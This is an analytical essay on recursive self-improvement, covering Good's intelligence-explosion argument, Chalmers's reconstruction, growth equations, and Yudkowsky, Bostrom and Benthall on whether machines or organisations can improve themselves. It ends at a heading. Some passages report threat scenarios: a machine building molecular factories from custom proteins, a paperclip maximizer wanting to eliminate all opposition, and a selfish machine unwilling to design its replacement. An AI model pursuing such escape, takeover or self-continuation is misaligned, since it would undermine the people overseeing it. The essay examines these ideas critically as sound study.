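# Recursive self-improvement in machines, organisations and economies

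## Good's argument and the assumptions behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or builds a successor that is better at making them. The best-known argument that this process could run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer machine, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Firms, research communities, cities and economies also outperform any individual and work on getting better at what they do. Either they are already doing what Good expected of his machine, or they lack something that his argument assumes.

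### The passage of 1965

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument takes up one short paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

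Good said the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most people who quote him leave out this condition, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good relied on the machine to explain how to control it, rather than assuming that people would know. The condition affects only whether people can stop inventing. In Good's argument, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile.

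He had been circling the idea for years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, already had a sufficiently good machine designing a better one, followed by an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in human extermination. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The 1965 paper was more careful about the date and held it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. That counts against Good's sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it leaves the argument alone, because the argument is conditional: *if* such a machine exists, an explosion follows. (Good may have had second thoughts about more than the date. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat that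 he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.)

### Chalmers's reconstruction

A machine that is better than people at designing machines can presumably design better machines than people can, but Good's paragraph does not explain why it should be able to design a machine better than itself.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). On his interpretation, the machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

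Chalmers then rebuilt the argument around three levels of intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

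The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain in software stops being extendible beyond a certain point, because making the copy more faithful no longer makes it more intelligent. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms look more promising, because their makers nearly always find ways to improve them.

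The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, which Chalmers turned into a mathematical induction. Let δ be the ratio of the intelligence of the first machine that surpasses its creator to that of its creator. Suppose that any machine at least δ times as intelligent as its maker can make another at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Then intelligence eventually passes any given level. If δ is 1.1, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a round and has increased a hundredfold after 49 rounds.

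Good's argument depends on an assumption that Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to challenge. He adds that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only over enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

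He argues for it only briefly. Small differences in ability between humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who produced the computer, whereas an average person would have produced nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it has little bearing on the thesis because it compares two people facing the same problem at the same time. The thesis concerns a sequence of designers, each of whom starts after their predecessors have made the easier improvements.

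Many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers's paper also restates the argument without that assumption, in a form that matters for firms and economies. Let G be any capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode, absent defeaters. Other capacities, such as doing science or keeping the peace, will grow only to the extent that they correlate with G or with the ability to create systems that have them. The restatement answers the doubt about intelligence, but its conclusion is weaker, since an explosion in programming ability might leave much else roughly unchanged.

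### What has to be true

Read with these repairs, the argument needs at least four things.

The argument assumes that designs more intelligent than the human brain are possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. In his 1962 essay, Good suggested that skulls, bones and the physics of neurons may be what keeps human brains at their present size, whereas a skull would not limit the size of a machine. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that machine intelligence had a ceiling that would leave computers extremely useful for retrieving information but uninspired at everything else. None of this shows how far intelligence can exceed the human level, or whether a path of small improvements leads there.

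Good's argument requires each generation to be better at design than the one before, because design ability produces the next improvement. His definition guarantees this only for the first machine, which surpasses people at everything, including design. The second machine could be "better" at chemistry or chess but no better at designing the third.

Good's argument assumes that intelligence is the only scarce input. Turning a design into a working machine also takes parts, power and testing, and greater intelligence does not automatically provide more of these. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of resources such as energy, though he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+. An editor's note printed beneath Good's 1962 essay warned that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence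 would make slow progress on them. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers regards missing or contrary motivation, in people or in machines, as the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Finally, the rounds must not grow much longer or the gains much smaller. Chalmers describes a sequence in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even over infinitely many rounds, these gains compound to a total improvement of only about 21 per cent. Every machine in the sequence designs a better one, as Good said it would, but there is no explosion. Whether real research behaves like this is an empirical question, and economists have measured something close to it in many industries. The length of a round is a separate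 variable. Chalmers gets his rapid timetable by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains, which speeds up thinking but not necessarily building and testing.

### Four different claims

People who argue about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that the term has no settled meaning and define four narrower ones.

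A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. This is a very weak condition, and Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably meet it. Better machine tools, for example, are used to make machine tools. A loop can exist whether or not progress speeds up.

*R&D automatability* is the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Research is fully automated only when machines do all the work, which can happen years later because slow adoption or regulation may keep people in jobs that machines could do. Even full automation does not guarantee faster progress. If a laboratory replaced its whole staff with software that did the same work at the same speed and cost, its rate of progress would not change.

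*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems can keep progress in AI speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware. A company that improves its products faster each year because it keeps doubling its staff and chips does not meet this definition, since the acceleration stops when the hiring and buying stop.

In the strict sense given in the same table, an *intelligence explosion* occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone outside mathematical economics means this literally. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, used the phrase for a rapid increase to far beyond the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. In 1962, Good used "explosive" more loosely, to mean only far faster than any science had developed before. The usual sense is the middle one, a rapid rise far past human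 ability that the improving system itself drives. Some writers include more than this. *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes the hypothesis to include both accelerating growth in some quantity and a break in human history, although the growth could occur without the break.

Good infers an explosion from a feedback loop in two sentences. Cunningham and colleagues specifically criticize his word "unquestionably", because the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input that the machines cannot supply holds back the loop.

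### The growth equation

One equation is enough to show what separates these claims:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the system's capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant k covers everything outside the loop, including the number of human researchers and the stock of hardware, which are assumed to stay fixed. The growth exponent, p, measures how strongly capability feeds into further improvement. When A is 1 per cent higher, it improves about p per cent faster. Economists call such a ratio of percentage changes an elasticity.

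Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A grows. If p equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, producing self-sustaining acceleration.

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year for any value of p.

| Growth exponent p | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A after 19 years | Time for A to reach 100 |
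|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 180 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 400 | 18 years |

In the bottom row, A reaches infinity at year 20. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and for any p above 1 it arrives after 1/((p − 1)k) years. With p at 1.1, it is a century away. No physical quantity can become infinite, and energy, materials or something else would run short long before year 20. The equation would then stop being true, so the singularity marks a date by which the model must have failed. The equation does not predict how far A gets before that failure.

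The three processes have entirely different futures, but in the year 5 column they are still within about 14 per cent of each other. People measure capability so roughly that an observer could easily fail to tell the processes apart until quite late.

The units of A also matter. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. So a claim about p means little until its author has said what A measures. One measure Cunningham and colleagues use is algorithmic efficiency, by which A doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system to a given level.

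The equation also shows that Chalmers's proportionality thesis does not by itself imply self-sustaining acceleration. If each machine improves on the last by exactly 10 per cent and every round takes a year, the result is ordinary exponential growth, with p equal to 1. This growth has no upper limit, but many economies have grown exponentially without an explosion. For p to exceed 1, the gains must be more than proportionate or the rounds must get shorter.

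Chalmers has a version in which the doubling times get shorter, which he calls the speed explosion and quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to p = 2 in the growth equation, because a faster computer both raises the base for the next gain and speeds up the designers. The example works only if every part of making a new computer speeds up along with the thinking.

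"Diminishing returns" covers two different situations. With p at 0.5, percentage growth slows but never stops, and A still reaches 100 after 180 years. In Chalmers's sequence of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, the gains shrink much faster, and the total improvement approaches a ceiling that further rounds cannot exceed. Showing that p is below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but it does not show that machines will stay near the human level.

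There is also no reason why p should stay the same for decades. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to vary, so a system might accelerate for a while and then stall when a neglected input becomes the bottleneck. They report values of p well below 1 for industries from farming to semiconductors. Their tentative calibration puts current AI development below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but moving towards it.

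### One person or many designers

Good compares his machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), but computers are designed by teams, using tools that other teams made and knowledge accumulated over generations. No individual could have done the job alone. A machine that is better at design than any one person may still be worse at it than the team that built it, and it must outperform that team for the next round of design to go better than the last.

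Chalmers slips from one human to several. His definition of AI+ mentions the most intelligent human, but his key inference concerns the most intelligent machine that *humans* can design. The example of Turing has the same problem. In Barrat's account of Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, Turing worked out the crucial method, but he and his colleagues designed the machines, and a staff of code-breakers read some four thousand messages a day.

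Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 equally able designers builds a machine that does the work of 50 of them. By any ordinary standard, the machine far surpasses each designer. But if it had to design its successor alone, it would have only a twentieth of the capacity that produced it, and would probably do worse than its makers did. If it joined the staff instead, it would raise the laboratory's design effort by 5 per cent, which is useful but not explosive. This calculation assumes that design effort adds up by headcount. Often it does not, because some problems can be solved by a single insight that no number of ordinary designers would have reached. The gap between surpassing each designer and surpassing the whole laboratory therefore depends on how far ability can substitute for numbers.

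Defenders of Good can close the gap in two ways. The first is to say that the explosion begins only when a machine surpasses the whole team. Chalmers's formal version permits this, since its starting point is "us". The argument is then sound at that step, but Good's ultraintelligent machine may arrive well before the explosion begins. The second is to make many copies of the machine and compare a team of machines with a team of people. Good had something like this in mind in 1962, when he expected machines to link up and act as one, with an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through speech, which is slow. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. But copies need hardware, so this reply depends on the assumption that nothing but intelligence is scarce. Large numbers also bring problems.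 In a note to the same essay, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation, "just as business organisations and countries can be too large".

Good's argument can also be applied to a large research laboratory. Such a laboratory far surpasses any one person at designing things, and it can redesign its own research methods, instruments and organisation. By Good's reasoning, it could make itself into a better laboratory, which could then make a better one again. Laboratories of this kind have existed for more than a century. Either one of the four assumptions fails for them but would hold for a machine, or the process Good described has been under way all along, too slowly to be called an explosion.

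## The case that only machines can improve themselves without limit

A research laboratory can replace its instruments, its methods and its managers, but it cannot give its researchers better brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks this limit distinguishes human progress from the progress a machine could make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar view of machines in a 2014 book, using a short formula for how fast a system improves.

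### The brain that nobody can edit

Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that brains of essentially the same design have produced all the technological progress in known history. People have used the gains from agriculture, science and computing to support more people and develop better methods and computers, but never to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. A machine could make comparable improvements to itself because its thinking is software, which it might rewrite or run on more hardware.

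Yudkowsky expects little from recursive improvement that leaves the brain itself unchanged. If human brains stayed as they are and nothing smarter took over the research, he finds it plausible that technology would change life about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it did between 1900 and 2000. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson had pressed him on a 1960s team that built computer tools for its own use but never took off. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input.

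The growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, makes the claim more exact. The quality of human researchers' brains is part of the constant k, but when a machine does its own research, the quality of the researcher rises with A. If a 1 per cent rise in A makes the researcher q per cent better, the exponent rises from p to p + q.

So a system that can improve its own thinking has a higher exponent than an otherwise identical one that can't, but not necessarily one above 1. If research with fixed brains has an exponent of 0.9, a q of 0.2 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the exponent is 0.3, growth still slows down with the same q. Yudkowsky notes that world output has grown roughly exponentially, and faster than population, even with fixed brains. But he also notes that the number of scientists has risen vastly, so the record doesn't show what p would be with outside inputs held constant.

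### What a machine gets back from thinking better

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further a system improves when it uses its gains in thinking to think better still. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction keeps growing when its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by the breakdown of fission products. If the factor had reached 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

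Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for a self-improving machine. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for steady gains in performance, so a machine that puts effort w into improving itself might get back only the logarithm of w. In base 10, an effort of 1,000 returns 3. Adding that 3 to the effort returns about 3.001, and further rounds add practically nothing.

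In the "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1. AI systems join a world economy that already grows exponentially, and the growth rate gradually rises. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months.

The "intelligence explosion" needs a factor well above 1 and short delays. The delays are short because the machine rewrites its own code or rents more computers instead of waiting for someone to build a chip factory. A constant factor, however large, gives only exponential growth. Growth becomes faster than exponential because the machine gets better at improving itself, which raises the factor. Yudkowsky therefore expects a system that improves itself without outside help to either stall early or take off, with slow, steady progress only in a narrow range between the two. This prediction doesn't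 cover systems that improve steadily because engineers keep working on them.

Most of Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are high comes from evolution. By his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*, while brains grew about fourfold. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Natural selection is slow and works without foresight, so engineers should find the same gains easier. Yudkowsky admits that the three species are arbitrary markers, and that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger along the way, which would make the later gains look easier than they were. The record also ends at the human level, though he sees no reason why the difficulty should jump just above that point. That's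 a fair default assumption, but nobody has measured the difficulty there.

Yudkowsky raises a harder objection himself. Much of what people can do and chimpanzees can't may come from language and large populations, which let people pass on what they learn and build on it. If learning to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, better brains won't bring another gain of that size. He replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way over the threshold, and that minds able to copy whole skills and thoughts to each other would accumulate knowledge far better than minds that have to talk. He may be right, but then a good part of the machines' advantage would come from how they connect with each other, and less from any single mind.

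### How much competition civilisation offers

Good's machine has to outperform the teams that build machines, not just each of their members. Yudkowsky thinks these teams, and civilisation as a whole, are much weaker than the number of brains suggests. Seven billion people with about 10^14 synapses each, firing 100 times a second, would perform nearly 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on problems relevant to a self-improving machine. Those who do must sleep, deal with bureaucracy and spend years learning what others already know. They exchange ideas through speech, so each listener has to rebuild the thought. Their brains also evolved for other tasks, so even a pocket calculator is better at multiplication than any of them.

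He suspects that, after all these deductions, a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to the problem. He doesn't estimate the deductions one by one, so this is a hunch. His evidence includes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. In a later note he concedes that Kasparov had been reading the team's online forum, which weakens the example substantially.

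The hunch also depends on why science gains so little from additional scientists. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, whose faults machines need not copy. But he also offers two explanations that don't blame institutions. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add people, or discoveries may have to come one after another, so that extra people can't help. He accepts that if either is correct, AI systems that spread onto new hardware won't scale much better than scientists do. He says the sociology of science isn't his field, and his paper leaves the question open.

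### One explosion or a shared one

Yudkowsky usually writes about a single machine, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He counts well-coordinated groups among the "agencies" that could improve themselves, and he describes two extreme forms an intelligence explosion might take.

In the local form, one project leaves all the others behind. AI designs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to the rest, and the leading projects keep their methods secret. The first system past the threshold turns a lead of a few days into one that nobody can close. In the distributed form, AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements. Each system gets most of its progress from the others, and none could take off alone, but the machine economy as a whole gets high returns.

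Whether the local or the distributed form occurs depends largely on how easily improvements spread. Hominids pulled away from chimpanzees because their useful mutations never reached the chimpanzees. Knowledge crosses borders, so countries that are behind can catch up. When Yudkowsky wrote, China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3. He leans towards the local form, mainly because he expects returns so high that the first project to find them would be finished before a second project found them. He came to take the distributed form more seriously because open-source chess programs improved faster as programmers shared their code.

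The distributed form makes it harder to contrast machines with organisations, because the system that improves itself is a collective, a market in which machines trade better algorithms. Humans are excluded because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. If that were possible, Yudkowsky's reasoning would apply to humans too, and he explicitly allows genetically engineered people and brain-computer interfaces as routes to self-improvement.

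### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's version is easier to put into numbers. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out his formula as follows:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (its resistance to improvement). Bostrom expects machines to have lower recalcitrance than people because of the physical properties of computers. He expects optimisation power to rise because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent system will use some of its intelligence to gain more.

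Benthall writes this as O = αI + β, where β is the effort of outside researchers and αI is the effort of the system itself. Suppose β is 1, α is 0.1 and R stays at 1. When I is 1, the researchers contribute ten elevenths of the effort. When I reaches 10, the system contributes half. When I reaches 100, the system contributes ten elevenths, and the yearly gain is ten times what it was at the start.

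This is a large speed-up in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls from 110 per cent a year to 11 per cent and then settles towards 10. With constant recalcitrance, the formula therefore ends in ordinary exponential growth. Benthall reads Bostrom as treating exponential growth as an explosion, but the growth here isn't self-sustaining acceleration, because the percentage rate never rises.

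How a system's growth unfolds depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. If the system already does nearly all the work on itself, O is proportional to I, and if R is proportional to I^s, the growth exponent is p = 1 − s. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, p is 2 and the equation has a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, p is 0 and the system improves by the same amount every year. A system that takes over the work on itself can follow either path, or any in between.

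### Benthall's reply

Benthall argues that recalcitrance may well rise, because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search harder for each new one. If recalcitrance and optimisation power both rise linearly with intelligence, intelligence grows linearly over time.

He then looks at one task, prediction, arguing that a system that can't improve its predictions can't improve its intelligence much either. His model predictor is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for rival hypotheses, and updates them as data come in. It could improve in four ways, and he finds an obstacle to each. It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose a better prior, because the prior is by definition what it starts with before learning anything.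 And it can gather better data, but only by interacting with the outside world, where data may be hard to get. Rewriting its own code would therefore improve it little, and further progress would depend mainly on faster hardware and better data.

The first two ceilings exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far below them real systems are. Chess suggests the distance can be large. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better software more than made up for having a fifth of the computing power, although human programmers wrote it. The point about priors depends on a definition. Engineers regularly try several designs on the same data and keep the best, and a machine could do the same when it builds its successor.

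The point about hardware and data is the strongest of the four. Benthall doesn't claim that it rules out an explosion, but if chips and data get more expensive as a system needs more of them, recalcitrance will rise however good the system's code is. Yudkowsky would reply that a real machine can get more of both by earning money, renting servers and running experiments. A company can do the same, and if chips and data limit progress, machines and companies have to buy them in the same markets.

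### What a company lacks

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an unsigned article in an online reference work, compares companies with superintelligent machines. It grants that companies far surpass individuals at work that many people can share. No single engineer at Boeing, for example, could design an airliner as good as the company's best. On work that can't be split up, a company does little better than its best employee. In 2010, a firm of Microsoft's size could not have beaten the world Go champion, even by picking its strongest player.

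According to Arbital, companies also show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. Attempts at deeper reform tend to produce bureaucracy. The article offers little evidence for these generalisations, but they aren't needed for its main point, which is that a company's intelligence consists almost entirely of human brains, and the company can't redesign them.

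The article contrasts companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Some of the AI's advantages would help it improve itself repeatedly, while others would only make it more powerful or more dangerous. A fixed advantage raises k in the growth equation, which speeds up growth once. Only an advantage that grows as the system improves can raise p.

| Advantage over a human company | Effect on recursion | Would a company staffed by AI systems share it? |
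|---|---|---|
| Can improve its own algorithms | Direct | Only if it can redesign or retrain its models |
| Thinks faster in sequence | Only if it keeps getting faster | Yes |
| Can become one larger mind | Only if it keeps growing | Partly, by moving to larger models |
| Can make copies that cooperate fully | Only if it can keep adding copies | Copies yes, full cooperation uncertain |
| Can end up far ahead of rival projects | None: the lead is a result of fast recursion | Only if it improves itself fast enough |
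| Finds tactics no human has imagined | None by itself | Perhaps |
| Acts before people can react | None by itself | Yes |
| Wants to eliminate all opposition | None | Depends on its goals |

Speed, size and copies all need computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, a machine can think faster, grow larger or run more copies only by making its software more efficient. These advantages therefore feed back into further improvement only through the first advantage, access to its own algorithms. If the system buys more chips instead, it may grow very quickly, but part of that growth comes from an outside input. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects that, for a given amount of computing power, more minds would help least, larger or faster minds would help more, and better-designed minds would help most.

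### A company staffed by AI systems

Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI models that it rents from a developer. The models can work day and night and think faster than people, and the company can add copies whenever it can pay for them. But it can't change how the models think, just as a laboratory can't redesign its researchers' brains. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this company has a larger k than competitors with human researchers, but about the same p.

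A company that develops its own models, however, can use its AI staff to design better AI staff, whereas human organisations have never been able to redesign the people who do their thinking. It is still an organisation, with budgets, a division of labour and perhaps human managers. So the argument from the unchanging brain separates systems that can redesign their thinkers from systems that can't, and some organisations are among those that can.

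A system may also have access to its own algorithm without knowing how to improve it. According to the online article *recursive self improvement*, self-improvement would be harder for designs such as neural networks than for a "seed AI" built for the purpose. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Their abilities come from enormous numbers of trained numerical weights that no programmer wrote, so even with access to the weights, a company usually improves a system by training it again, which requires chips, data and time and costs far more than editing a line of code.

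Full cooperation between copies is the advantage with the least support, and Arbital lists it without an argument. In Yudkowsky's description of the distributed form, large machine minds have to split into parts because they lack internal bandwidth, and the parts then pursue their own goals. He doubts this would happen, since insect colonies with a shared genetic interest don't seem to have such conflicts. But copies that start out identical may still see different information and work on different tasks, and somebody has to reconcile their results, so a company of AI systems could have some of the coordination problems of a company of people.

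### Whether "without limit" has an argument behind it

Yudkowsky argues that machines have a great deal of room to improve above the human level, not that they can improve for ever. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass on signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours. He also writes that growth would eventually reach physical bounds, though high ones, and says in a note that a machine's changes to its own code will reach a limit at some point.

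His argument requires the machine to get far enough before it reaches that ceiling. In his scenario, it becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular factories that make much better computers. Each step removes the limit on the one before. He takes seriously the objection that the machine might spend much of its time waiting for sensors and tools, which are slow to build.

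AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since partly tested one step in this scenario. It now predicts the structures of most proteins well, but no molecular factories have followed. The scenario could still be right, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence that would know how to use those predictions. But the example shows that most of the building can remain to be done after the thinking part of a problem is solved.

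The absence of a limit also does not distinguish machines from organisations, because in the growth equation a laboratory with an exponent of 0.5 has no upper limit either. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine gains a higher exponent by redesigning its own thinking. How much higher depends on returns, which neither he nor Bostrom had the data to estimate.

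## The case that organisations already improve themselves

An organisation can redesign part of its own thinking if its computers count as part of the organisation. Benthall, the critic of Bostrom's formula, argues from this point in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. He takes the usual case for worrying about superintelligent machines and applies it to organisations.

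### Benthall's premises

In the usual scenario, as Benthall understands it, a machine well above human intelligence improves its own thinking until it is very powerful and seeks more resources. This could be disastrous if its goals were unfriendly to people, and they probably would be unless its makers took precautions.

Benthall defines an organisation as a group of people who coordinate their work, together with the information technology they use. A bank, for example, includes its fraud-detection software and the servers that run it. He considers organisations intelligent because economists routinely model them as having preferences, and because they are good at getting what they prefer.

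This definition weakens Yudkowsky's argument about the brain that nobody can edit. A bank can't rewrite its analysts' brains, but it can rewrite its software, and some of its thinking now happens there. How much this helps depends on software's share of the thinking, which Benthall doesn't estimate. If software takes up 10 per cent of the time in a research project and people take up the rest, infinitely fast software would shorten the project by only 10 per cent. If software took up 90 per cent, the project could run ten times as fast.

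He also claims that many organisations are vastly better than any individual at the skills they need, and that they actively try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying analytic software and computing power, and sometimes paying for AI research. He admits that he asserts his main points without much argument. It's easy to accept that organisations try, but hiring analysts and buying computers doesn't show that the process is recursive. A firm that hires ten more analysts every year may be no better at improving itself in the tenth year than in the first.

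### The objection from versatility

Benthall had already put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and Benthall's post quotes the reply. Muehlhauser defined superhuman intelligence as being at least as good as people at just about every skill, including proving theorems, manipulating others and composing music. He said an organisation may be better than the median human at digging oil wells, but he knew of none better at everything. He added that organisations consist of people and so have people's limits. They aren't particularly rational by the standards of cognitive science, and their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

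Benthall answers the point about skulls by noting that his definition of an organisation includes its computers, and many organisations already use warehouses full of them. On versatility, he says that only the skills an organisation needs for its goals should count, and an oil company doesn't need musical skill. He adds in the comments that skills take resources to develop and maintain, so a machine that could redesign itself would drop every skill its goals didn't require, even if it started with general intelligence.

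A reader objected that generality is the ability to *learn* new skills. Deep Blue could never learn anything but chess, while people can learn to play the flute even though their distant ancestors never saw one. Benthall replied that an organisation that needs a flute player hires one.

This is a good reply, and it shows that organisations are more versatile than Muehlhauser allowed. But an organisation can hire only people with skills that already exist. To improve beyond what the best available people can do, it has to combine their skills well or develop something new.

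Neither man's standard fits Good's argument very well. Benthall's is too easy to meet, because Deep Blue would count as superintelligent for beating the world champion at the only thing it was built to do. Muehlhauser's is too demanding, because in Chalmers's restatement of the argument a single capacity that feeds back into itself is enough. An organisation that was hopeless at music but excellent at designing better organisations would qualify. Benthall's examples are organisations that are good at drilling, investing or research, which are different skills from designing better organisations.

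### More than one further improvement, or less

The best exchange in the comments is about whether a firm's improvements build on each other. One reader granted that an organisation can replace its people and change how they work together, but thought it has to find each improvement separately.

Benthall gave the example of an issue tracker, a program that software companies use to record faults and planned features. Several companies write their own, and their programmers use it to organise work on the tracker itself, so an improvement to it makes the next one easier. Another reader mentioned Eclipse, a program for writing programs, which its developers use to write Eclipse itself.

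The sceptical reader then argued more narrowly that one improvement in a firm might lead to others, but a runaway process needs each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement on average. This average is the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. The reader put it far below 1 for companies, and suggested comparing powers of 0.9 with powers of 1.1. The 50th power of 0.9 is about 0.005, while the 50th power of 1.1 is about 117. The other side answered that a factor above 1 just means exponential growth, which some companies achieve, as does the whole economy at a few per cent a year.

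Nobody in the exchange had measured the factor, and growth figures alone aren't enough to determine it. Suppose the factor is 0.5, so that each improvement leads, on average, to half of another one. A single new idea then produces 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 improvements. The feedback doubles the value of every idea people contribute, but the process dies out if they stop contributing. A firm with this factor could still grow exponentially for decades by hiring more people every year.

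A better issue tracker saves programmers some time, but they spend only part of their day on it, and once each fault reaches the right person quickly there is little left to gain. Eclipse is probably a much stronger example because its developers do much of their work in it, though a better editor doesn't give them better ideas about what to build.

Other readers argued about size. One called organisations "highly disanalogous to potential AIs" because they suffer from severe diminishing returns. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A third suspected that every system with many parts has this problem, since the work of coordinating the parts grows faster than their number. A reader who knew about large databases disagreed, calculating that one directory computer can keep track of ten billion storage computers, and that a second layer of directories multiplies that by another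 ten billion while adding only one step to each search. This reader concluded that the builders would "run out of planet" before coordination became a serious burden.

The database example works because the data divide into pieces that computers can handle independently. The same reader conceded that nobody knows how to run some kinds of search this way. Redesigning a company looks more like those searches, because changing how one department works usually affects several others.

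### Engelbart's three levels

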